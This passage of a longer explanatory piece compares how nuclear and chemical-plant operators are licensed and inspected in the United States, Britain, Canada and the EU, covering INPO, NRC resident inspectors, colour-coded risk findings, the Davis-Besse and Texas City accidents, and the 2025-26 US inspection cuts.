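By then the industry had its own system of checks. Nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly in response to the Kemeny Commission's call for them to police their own standards. They had a strong common interest in doing so, because an accident at one plant could lead the public to demand that every plant close.

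INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch crews at work and in the simulator, and grade the plant. A working operator from another company may spot bad habits that an official would miss. INPO keeps the reports from the public, on the theory that people will then talk more freely. But the heads of the other companies learn the grades, and the industry's mutual insurer has charged lower premiums to plants with good grades.

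INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but managers did not fix the problems. After the NRC shut the plant down, INPO's president told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure from INPO seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

INPO also runs the accreditation of training programmes. A plant assesses its own programme, a team visits to check it, and the plant's managers then answer questions from an accrediting board with members from inside and outside the industry. The board can put a programme on probation. The NRC gives weight to accreditation when it licenses operators. If a candidate has completed an accredited programme that uses an acceptable simulator, the company can certify this instead of listing every course.

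How far the NRC could rely on INPO became a legal question. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for nuclear plant staff, and the NRC responded with a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the policy statement was not enough, because Congress had wanted binding requirements. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 that requires plants to use the systems approach to train nine groups of staff, including maintenance technicians and shift technical advisors. Plants can still comply by getting INPO's accreditation, but the NRC can now enforce the rule if a training programme is poor.

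### Britain and Canada

Britain has no state examination for reactor operators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation grants a site licence with 36 standard conditions, two of which cover staff competence. Condition 10 requires the company to make adequate arrangements for training everyone on site who is responsible for work that may affect safety. Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced persons to do such work. The company must also appoint "duly authorised persons", where appropriate, to control and supervise operations that may affect the plant's safety.

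At a British nuclear power station, authorised persons include the engineers at the reactor's control desk. Before appointing them, the company typically assesses them on a simulator and has a panel of senior staff interview them. The regulator can require the company to submit its arrangements for approval, and the company may not then change them without the regulator's agreement. The regulator can also tell the company that an authorised person is unfit, and the company must then stop using that person in the role. To decide when to do this, it normally inspects how the company makes its appointments rather than examining the individuals itself.

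Canada combines the two systems. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies reactor operators and shift supervisors by name, for five years at a time. Companies train and examine the candidates under the commission's requirements. In practice this is close to the American system, since American companies can write and mark the written exam. The biggest difference from Britain is that in Canada and the United States an official has to approve each person before they start.

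Supporters of the British model argue that the employer knows its plant and staff better than the state does, and that the model keeps responsibility with the company. If the state had passed an operator who then caused an accident, the company could try to shift some of the blame to the state. Condition 12 also covers more people than an American operator licence does, including maintenance fitters, contractors and anyone else whose work may affect safety. Their mistakes, such as a badly repaired valve, can be as dangerous as an operator's.

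The case for a state licence is still that an employer with shifts to fill has a reason to pass weak candidates, and an official does not. The British regulator can look for falling standards, but only through inspection, and it would probably notice them after some of the weaker candidates had started work.

Comparing accident records would not settle which model is better. Serious accidents are too rare, and most of Britain's power reactors have been gas-cooled designs with large graphite cores that heat up slowly after a fault, which gives their crews more time to think.

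### Reactors with few licensed operators

The usual rules set crew size per reactor, which suits large plants better than groups of small ones. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan from NuScale, a reactor designer, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, with no separate shift technical advisor. NuScale argued that its reactors shut down and cool themselves without human help.

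In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, and the agency has since taken this reasoning further. Its new rules for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Developers can still apply under the older rules instead. The NRC announced nine guidance documents to accompany Part 53.

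Part 53 creates a category of plant whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with an accident. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that "generally licensed reactor operators" can replace individually licensed ones at these plants. A regulation grants a general licence to everybody who meets its terms, without individual applications. The employer trains and tests the operators under an NRC-approved programme, but no federal examiner watches each of them in a simulator. The change brings these plants close to the British model, and Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes it as reducing the need for site-specific operator licensing.

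There is a good argument for this. An examination costs a lot, and its main benefit is that operators make better decisions in an emergency. If operators don't need to make any decisions to keep the public safe, the money may be better spent on checking the design. But the NRC then depends heavily on the designer's safety analysis being right, and in the 1970s such analyses neglected small leaks.

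Operators might still be able to endanger a reactor that does not need them. At Three Mile Island, the crew overrode emergency pumps that had started automatically. A designer therefore has to show both that nobody needs to act and that a confused operator, or a maintenance worker on an ordinary day, cannot disable the features that are supposed to make operators unnecessary.

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May, proposes a Part 57 for very small reactors and others that pose a similarly low risk. In September the agency proposed a wider overhaul that would add "flexibility" to the licensing of control-room staff, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The overhaul would also cover existing plants, which still rely on their crews in an accident, so the argument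 for generally licensed operators does not apply to them.

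## Since 1979: how nuclear regulators inspect a reactor

A licensed crew depends on pumps, valves and records that it cannot check by itself. In the United States, the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant full-time, do much of the outside checking. The agency extended a 1974 trial of resident inspectors to every operating plant after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since July, assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three.

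### A resident's day

Residents typically start in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the crew which equipment is out of service. They then attend the plant's morning meeting and review new entries in its corrective action programme, a database where staff report anything wrong, from a dripping pipe to a failed pump. They spend much of the rest of the day walking through the plant and watching tests and repairs. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, they also respond to accidents, hear workers' allegations and publish their assessment every quarter.

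A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to give resident inspectors the same access as a regular employee, immediately, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The company must also provide a rent-free office.

At least one resident inspector should be on site every weekday. Inspectors must also spend 50 hours a year at the plant at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the company can't predict. A plant runs for roughly 5,700 such hours a year, so inspectors may be present for less than 1% of them. Operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty, which is a good reason to want more inspection at these times.

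Resident inspectors are generalists, so the NRC sends specialists from its regional offices to inspect subjects such as radiation protection, engineering calculations and emergency planning. Unless a warning would defeat the purpose, it normally announces these visits so that the right records and people are available.

Even with resident inspectors, the NRC sees only a small part of the work at a plant. Until recently the standard programme provided about 2,000 hours of inspection a year. At a plant with 800 employees each working 1,800 hours a year, that is about one hour of inspection for every 700 hours of work. Inspectors therefore choose what the NRC calls a "smart" sample of the equipment and activities that matter most for safety, instead of a random one. This makes good use of their time, but it depends on knowing in advance where the danger is.

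Inspectors are not allowed to advise a company on how to fix a problem or recommend a contractor, since they may later have to judge the repair. If they see someone about to do something unsafe, they have to speak up at once, even if this means losing the evidence for a violation.

### Friends, shares and fees

Resident inspectors work beside the same people for years and often live in the same town. The NRC limits a posting to ten years (the limit used to be seven) and normally requires at least four years elsewhere before an inspector can return to a site. An inspector may need years to learn which noises and readings are normal at a plant, but after a long posting may have grown used to things that ought to cause alarm.

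Conflict-of-interest rules bar inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in companies on a list the NRC publishes, which includes plant owners. A federal criminal law also bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. Neither rule can stop an inspector from hoping for a job offer in a few years.

Nuclear companies pay for their own inspections. The NRC bills them by the hour, at about $318 in 2025, and also charges an annual fee of around $5 million per reactor. Steamboat owners in 1838 also paid for their inspections, giving the money directly to the inspectors, but a nuclear company cannot choose its inspector or withhold payment after a bad report.

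### Measuring danger

Until April 2000, the NRC graded plants through general assessments. According to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), people considered those grades inconsistent and highly subjective. The Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced them, divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Three concern the reactor: preventing the events that start accidents, keeping the systems that respond to them ready, and keeping the barriers around the fuel intact. The other four are emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security.

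The process uses findings from baseline inspections, which every plant receives however well it performs, and performance indicators that companies report every quarter. One indicator is how often the reactor has had an unplanned emergency shutdown, or "scram". The NRC converts the count to a rate per 7,000 hours of running, and a rate above three is a bad sign. A reactor with four scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5, which is over the threshold.

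Findings are harder to compare because a faulty pump and a missing fire door have little in common. The NRC therefore converts most reactor findings into a single measure, core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year that the fuel will overheat and be damaged. Engineers calculate it through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that each safety system then fails.

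The method came into nuclear regulation with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf describe its three levels: damage to the core, release of radiation from the containment building, and harm to people and the environment. They point out that the 1975 study used uncertain data on equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing. Later assessments cover more of these causes, but they still leave out any fault that nobody thought of.

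The colour of a finding depends on how much it raised the core damage frequency. The table gives the thresholds and what the NRC normally does about a single finding of each colour.

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 1 in a million | The company fixes the problem; baseline inspection continues |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check the cause and the repair |
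| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection looks for similar problems elsewhere in the plant |
| Red | Over 1 in 10,000 | A large team examines how the whole plant is run |

If each of America's roughly 94 reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the country could expect one damaged core about every 106 years. A Red finding adds at least 1 in 10,000 per year to the frequency at one plant. The NRC uses thresholds ten times stricter for faults that could cause a large early release of radiation. For emergency planning, radiation protection and security, where a core damage figure makes little sense, it uses decision charts.

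### One finding, with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A plant has two emergency diesel generators to power its pumps if the grid fails. A mechanic fits the wrong part to the first diesel's cooling system. The engine still starts and passes its short monthly test, but it would overheat within a few hours. Thirty days later, a resident inspector watching a test notices that the temperature is still climbing when the test ends. The company investigates and finds the wrong part.

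Inspectors first ask whether the company should have prevented the mistake and whether it is more than minor. Here the answer to both is yes. An NRC risk analyst then works out the danger:

- The chance of losing grid power in a year is 3%.
- The chance that the second diesel fails is 5%.
- The chance that the remaining defences fail, including a steam-driven pump and the return of grid power, is also 5%.

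With the first diesel certain to fail, the core damage frequency from this sequence is 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 75 in a million per year. Normally the first diesel also has a 5% chance of failing, and the frequency is 3.75 in a million. The fault therefore added about 71 in a million per year, but it lasted only 30 days. Multiplying by 30/365 gives 5.9 in a million, a White finding.

Fairly small changes in the assumptions can change the colour. If the wrong part had been there for 60 days, the result would be 11.7 in a million, which is Yellow. If the company could show that the crew had a 90% chance of fixing the engine in time, it would be 0.6 in a million, which is Green. Companies therefore have good reason to hire their own risk analysts and argue about these assumptions, and they usually know more about the engine than the NRC does.

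The agency sends the company a letter giving the finding's preliminary colour. The company can reply in writing or ask for a meeting, and can appeal against the final decision. The finding then goes into the "action matrix", a five-column table that determines how much attention a plant gets. Plants with only Green results are in the first column. One White finding moves a plant to the second, where it gets an extra inspection at its own expense once it has worked out the cause and made repairs. Poor indicators count alongside findings, and several problems together can push a plant further along, up to the fifth column, where it may not operate.

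Most of these findings bring no fine, and Green findings bring little formal action. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, inspectors recorded two Green findings after an inspection that ended in March 2026. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the report it sent the company in August, classifies both as "non-cited violations", which the company must correct but need not answer unless it wants to contest them. The main sanctions are publicity, extra inspection and the cost of dealing with both. These are mild penalties for a well-run company, but they have the advantage that the NRC can inspect a plant more closely without first proving a case in court.

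### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel over an area about the size of a football. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it was not designed to hold that pressure. If it had burst, the emergency pumps would have had to keep the core cool.

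The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boron to help control the chain reaction. The control rods pass through nozzles in the lid, and one nozzle had cracked. Water leaked out and evaporated, leaving boric acid that corroded the steel for years.

Earlier clues included rust-coloured particles that kept clogging filters inside the containment building and boric acid that workers repeatedly had to clean off the air coolers. The resident inspectors knew about both. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, plant staff photographed reddish-brown deposits running down from the lid and attached the picture to an entry in the corrective action programme. The NRC's inspector general later found that at least one resident had seen the entry but had not recognised its importance or alerted the regional office.

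Headquarters, meanwhile, knew about the danger of cracks. In early 2001 a plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around similar nozzles, which could have made a nozzle break off. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision. Headquarters had also relied on the company's false account of its earlier inspections of the lid.

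The residents thus saw the deposits but did not connect them to the cracks that worried headquarters, which had not seen the photograph. A mistake was also more likely because Davis-Besse had a good reputation, the regional office was busy with plants in worse trouble, and the site had at one point gone months without its second resident. The colour-coded system did not help either, since the plant was in the best column of the action matrix. Risk models can readily calculate the effect of a failed pump, but they mostly assumed that the vessel's steel lid, which has no moving parts, would hold. The NRC still warns inspectors that risk rankings do not fully capture the importance of such passive parts.

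In 2003 the NRC graded the problem Red. It later estimated the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, or 60 times the Red threshold. The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Separate juries convicted two former plant workers of concealing information from the NRC.

The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids at similar plants, and many owners replaced theirs. The NRC also trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, monitored unfilled resident inspector posts more closely and improved how it shares lessons between plants. From 2006 it gave more weight to a plant's safety culture, meaning how seriously its managers and staff take safety when it conflicts with other goals. These changes addressed the causes, but Davis-Besse is still strong evidence that an inspector on site can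 miss a problem, or that nobody with authority may hear about it.

### Hold points in Britain

Davis-Besse's owner needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, although American plants normally restart after refuelling without it. British regulators routinely require such permission at hold points, which are stages that an operator may not pass until the regulator agrees.

The standard conditions attached to every site licence let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) divide a construction, modification or commissioning project into stages and require its consent before each. Condition 30 requires periodic shutdowns for maintenance, and ONR can require its consent before the reactor restarts. Another condition lets ONR order a company to stop an operation.

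ONR normally assigns each site an inspector who visits regularly but is not based there. It relies more heavily on the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. The licence conditions mostly set goals and let the company decide how to meet them, so the company has to write down its reasoning, and ONR's specialists look for flaws in it.

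Hunterston B, a gas-cooled plant in Scotland, is a good example. Its reactor cores were stacks of graphite bricks with channels for fuel and control rods, and the bricks cracked as they aged. If enough of them had cracked, an earthquake could shift them and stop control rods from going in. The safety case for one reactor allowed 350 cracks of the most worrying kind. In 2018 an inspection suggested it had slightly more, and it stayed shut. Its owner, EDF, spent more than two years on tests, computer models and a new safety case with a higher limit. In August 2020 ONR let the reactor restart, but only for about six months of operation before the next inspection.

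A hold point shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. An inspector who wants to stop a running reactor must justify the order, while the company loses money every day the reactor is shut. At a hold point, the company must persuade the regulator before it can earn anything, so it has a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly. But the regulator comes under pressure too, because everyone can see that the reactor is waiting for its approval. ONR also bases its decisions largely on documents the company has written. A hold point without a physical inspection of the reactor's lid might not have caught the problem at Davis-Besse, where the company gave a false account of its own inspections.

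### Fewer hours

While Britain keeps its hold points, the United States has cut inspection sharply since 2024. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to find ways to make oversight more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens". In July 2025 inspectors began checking the minimum number of items each procedure allows, rather than a number in the middle of the range. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed much larger cuts. The NRC gives the following annual hours per site, including the 2025 changes.

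| Area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan with some changes on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but made it smaller and less frequent. The staff had proposed cutting engineering inspection from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners cut it further, to one 175-hour inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Engineering teams look for design flaws that a resident inspector is unlikely to notice on a daily walk.

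Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the work from visiting specialists. Inspectors will watch half as many of the licensed operators' training sessions and operating tests as before, although residents still observe the crew during other inspections. In security, the NRC retired its separate procedure for inspecting fitness-for-duty programmes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The rules on drugs, alcohol and working hours still apply.

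A less visible change affects which findings the public sees. A problem now generally must have had some "actual impact" to count as Green. If it only reduced a safety margin, or might have caused trouble later, it is minor, and inspectors normally leave minor problems out of their public reports, though companies still have to correct them. The staff argued that the old test was subjective, and they had evidence, since some regional offices had recorded far more Green findings than others. But the deposits photographed at Davis-Besse in 2000 would probably have counted as minor under the new test, because nobody then knew that they had damaged anything. The Midwest regional office, which oversees Davis-Besse, declined to concur with the staff paper. The NRC did not publish the objection it received to the new test.

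### Do safer plants need less inspection?

The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer. It found that between the early 2000s and recent years, scrams fell by about half and events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60%. Findings worse than Green fell by about 70%, though part of that drop came from new thresholds for security. Inspection hours fell by only 7% over the same period. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that several areas took a lot of time and produced very few findings.

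The first two trends are good evidence that plants run better than they did. Scrams are easy to count, and a company can't hide them. But these trends don't show how much of the improvement was due to inspection. The number of findings is weaker evidence, because inspectors find less when they look less. Green findings were lowest in 2020, when the pandemic kept many inspectors away from the plants, and rose afterwards. An inspection may also find nothing because the company expected it and fixed the problems beforehand.

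The staff put less weight on Green findings for some of these reasons, but they acknowledged that without large team inspections "some latent issues may be missed" and signs of declining safety might be found later. They plan to review the results by December 2028, and the commissioners told them they could restore inspections if safety declined significantly. This safeguard is only useful if the decline shows up before an accident, and Davis-Besse's decline did not show up in its indicators.

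The industry supports the cuts. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, points out in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that inspectors will still spend over 1,200 hours a year at a plant, and more if it performs badly. It also says the United States is the only country that requires at least two full-time resident inspectors at every plant. A member of the Senate EPW Committee, which oversees the NRC, welcomed the savings in staff and money, according to the record of the committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

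The fee savings are small for a plant. At $318 an hour, 773 fewer hours save about $246,000 a year, which a large reactor earns in roughly six hours. Companies probably care more about the time their own staff save on preparing documents and answering questions. The NRC's freed staff can work on applications for new reactors, and the agency described its resources as moving "from oversight to licensing".

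Some critics accept part of this reasoning. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, told Nilsen for *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that a reduction was not bad in itself but needed careful evaluation. An NRC employee told her that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought inspectors would overlook more.

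Security is more contentious. Since the attacks of September 2001, the NRC has run mock assaults on each plant every three years to test its guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) reports that the agency decided in April 2026 to phase out the drills it leads. The group, which often criticises the industry, objects that this removes an independent test. Accident statistics are little help in judging that objection, because attackers can deliberately target a plant's weakest point.

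In a case from October 2026, workers at the Dresden plant in Illinois found a corroded battery connection, which broke during maintenance. The battery belonged to a backup system for shutting the reactor down safely. The NRC began a special inspection, partly because the company's routine checks had missed the corrosion and partly because other plants had had similar problems (gHale, 2026, *Special Inspection Ordered for IL Nuclear Plant*). The agency can evidently still send a team when it learns of a fault, but the cuts affect its chances of finding one before something breaks.

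### Staff and independence

The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in the two years to June 2026. Most had retired voluntarily. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July it had used neither. It had only awarded bonuses, worth $335,000 in total, to 18 people. New resident inspectors need long training, so experienced ones are hard to replace even when there is money to hire.

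The NRC's relationship with the White House has also changed. President Trump fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and significant NRC rules now need White House review before the public sees them. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, sit on a board steering the NRC's reforms. Three serving officials told him that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of that department or the White House. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation.

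The administration replies that the NRC held back nuclear power for decades and that elected leaders should be able to change this. An independent regulator can indeed be too cautious, since it gets the blame for accidents but little credit for cheap, clean electricity. But reactor inspectors sometimes have to recommend an expensive shutdown on incomplete evidence, as at Davis-Besse in 2001, and they need managers who will back them. Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She compared this to Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where officials had been too close to the company that ran the plant.

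In September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, both Democrats, wrote to the NRC's chairman about the combined effect of its reforms, which cover 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for every internal objection that staff had filed. They also asked what decline in performance would make the agency restore a requirement it had removed, a threshold that the commissioners' March decision had left undefined.

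## 1974 to today: chemical plants, where the employer usually certifies the operator

The European Union has about 11,000 sites that hold enough dangerous material to cause a major accident, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees roughly 12,000 under similar rules. These sites range from oil refineries to cold stores that use ammonia as a refrigerant. Resident inspectors are very rare, and most operators hold no state licence. Companies analyse their own hazards and train their operators, and inspectors check how well they do it.

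### Five accidents

In June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works near Flixborough in England, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people. No qualified mechanical engineer had checked the pipe's design. European and American rules now require companies to review such plant modifications before making them.

In July 1976 a plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud over nearby towns that contained dioxin, a very toxic by-product. Officials took more than a week to learn what was in the cloud. The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982.

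In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Congress then required companies to tell communities what chemicals they held, and in 1990 it ordered two agencies to write accident-prevention rules.

In July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump whose safety valve had been removed for maintenance, and the resulting explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that an official inspection the month before had been too superficial to test the platform's safety. Britain then began to require safety cases offshore.

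In October 1989, flammable gas escaped during maintenance at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded, killing 23 workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety rule in 1992.

### How the Seveso system works

The current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, sorts sites into two tiers by the amount of each dangerous substance they may hold. These are some of the thresholds.

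| Substance | Lower tier from | Upper tier from |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Ammonium nitrate, standard fertiliser grade | 1,250 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

For methyl isocyanate, the upper tier starts at 150 kilograms. About 40 tonnes escaped at Bhopal.

A company cannot avoid the rules by keeping several similar substances just under their limits, because it has to divide the quantity of each by its limit and add up the results. The rules apply if the total is 1 or more. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, both toxic to breathe, has 6/10 of one lower threshold and 25/50 of the other. The total is 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier. It is not in the upper tier, because its total against the upper thresholds is 0.365.

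Every site must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents and take all necessary measures to prevent them. Upper-tier sites, about 43% of the total, must also produce a safety report. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) requires the report to show that the company has put its policy and a safety management system into effect. The report must also identify the ways a major accident could happen and show that the company has dealt with them. The company must review this report, a form of safety case, at least every five years.

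Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has a programme based on a systematic assessment of each site's hazards. They must send the company their conclusions within four months, and return within six months if they found an important breach.

The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that from 2019 to 2022, inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least annually, down from 69% in the previous four years, and 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65%. Several governments blamed the pandemic for missed visits. The other upper-tier sites were in hazard-based programmes, so missing an annual visit was not necessarily a breach. Authorities had not tested 21% of off-site emergency plans in the previous three years.

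Governments must close a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Nine countries closed 67 sites for this reason in those four years, or 0.6% of the total. The other 18 reported no closures. It is hard to tell whether their plants were all good enough or their inspectors were reluctant to close any.

The European Commission treats the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive works. It reports about 22 major accidents a year, but this seems to include near misses, and without them the figure is about 16. These figures can't show how many accidents the inspections prevented, because there is no comparison group of similar plants outside the directive and countries can take two years to report an accident publicly.

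### Britain: COMAH and the offshore safety case

Britain applies the Seveso rules through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which it kept after leaving the European Union. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces COMAH jointly with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales, according to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*. Together they are called the competent authority, and they recover their costs from the companies. At nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place.

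The authority must examine every upper-tier safety report and tell the company its conclusions. A new upper-tier site may not start up until the company has received them, which makes the examination a kind of hold point. But COMAH sites do not need a site licence as nuclear sites do, and once a plant is running, the authority normally needs a reason to stop it.

If the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit all or part of the site from operating. The notice must give reasons and a date, and the company can appeal to an employment tribunal. The authority must consider whether the company has seriously failed to do what inspectors required after an earlier visit. For example, if an inspector sets a deadline for repairing broken gas detectors at a chlorine store and later finds that the company has missed it, the delay counts towards closing the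 store.

Oil and gas platforms face a stricter test, because the regulator has to accept a platform's safety case before production starts. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* forbid the operator to start or continue operations if the regulator says the measures in the safety case are insufficient. Companies must also have independent specialists check the equipment that matters most for safety, such as fire pumps and shut-off valves.

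Cullen favoured safety cases because a company that has to argue that its own platform is safe must first work out what could go wrong. A government checklist can leave managers believing that safety is the inspector's job. But a company writing a safety case may assume from the start that its platform is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

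### Two federal rules in the United States

OSHA's process safety rule protects workers at plants that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical or flammable material. Four of its requirements are especially relevant to inspection and licensing.

In a **hazard analysis**, a team that includes someone with experience running the process goes through the plant section by section. In the most common method, the team asks what would happen if a pipe had no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction, and asks similar questions about temperature, pressure and level. When considering too high a level in a tank filled by a pump, for example, the team asks what would stop the pump if the gauge stuck. The team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends improvements. The company must update the analysis at least every five years.

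Under **management of change** rules, before a company changes equipment, chemicals or procedures, it must write down the technical reason, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who has to approve it. It must also train the people affected before they start work on the changed process. These rules would have covered the temporary pipe at Flixborough, but they exempt replacing a part with an identical one.

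Employers must train operators in the process and its procedures, with a refresher at least every three years. They must record how they checked that each worker understood the training, but OSHA does not set a pass mark or send an examiner. For workers already running a process when the rule took effect, the employer could skip the initial training by certifying in writing that those workers had the knowledge and skills to do the job safely.

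Every three years the company must certify that it has audited its own compliance. The auditor must know the process but can be an employee.

EPA followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which is meant to also protect people outside the plant. Companies must estimate the worst possible release, coordinate with local emergency services and send EPA a summary of their plan. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes three levels. Program 1 has few requirements and covers processes that have had no recent accident affecting people outside the plant and have no homes, schools or other public places within reach of the worst release. Program 3 covers the most hazardous industries and has prevention rules almost identical to OSHA's. Program 2 covers the rest.

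### Texas City: a plant with much paperwork

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, was subject to both federal rules and had procedures, audits and hazard analyses under them. On 23 March 2005 its operators were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot distillation tower. The liquid at the bottom should have been about six and a half feet deep, but the operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge could not measure anything above about ten feet, and it wrongly showed the level slowly falling. A separate high-level alarm did not go off.

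The tower overflowed, and flammable liquid ran into an old vent stack that opened straight into the air. The liquid erupted from the top of the stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured 180 other people.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found failures in each of the four areas that OSHA's rule is supposed to control. The company let people use the trailers before finishing the management-of-change review for them. Hazard analyses had not dealt properly with overfilling the tower. The refinery had cut its training staff from 28 to eight and gave operators no simulator on which to practise abnormal start-ups. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. Audits and surveys had shown managers that equipment was worn out and that workers feared a disaster, but many of the problems remained. Managers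 paid more attention to the low rate of personal injuries, which mostly reflects slips, cuts and falls and is a poor measure of the chance of an explosion.

OSHA had visited the refinery after earlier deaths there but had not prioritized planned, in-depth inspections of process safety. An inspector who spent a few days checking for required documents could have found most of them on file. The inspector would have had to test the level alarm, or ask an operator what they would do if the gauge was wrong, to discover that the documents did not match how the work was done.

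After the explosion, OSHA fined BP $21 million, then a record. In 2007 it began a national programme of detailed refinery inspections. When it returned to BP's refinery in 2009, it found that the company had still not fixed many of the problems despite the fine, and proposed a further $87 million in fines. BP paid $50.6 million in 2010 to settle the part of those fines that covered unrepaired faults.

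### West: a plant hardly visited

OSHA had last inspected the fertiliser depot at West in 1985. EPA fined the company $2,300 in 2006 over its risk management plan, and the federal agency that regulates transport of hazardous materials fined it $5,250 in 2012. Both fines concerned ammonia. The plan did not cover an explosion of ammonium nitrate, and did not have to, because that chemical was on neither OSHA's process safety list nor EPA's risk management list.

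The process safety rule also did not apply to the depot's ammonia, because OSHA exempted retailers and counted a business that sold mostly to farmers as a retailer. OSHA tried to narrow this exemption in 2015, but a federal court overturned the change in 2016 because OSHA had not followed the full rule-making procedure. Ammonium nitrate is still on neither list.

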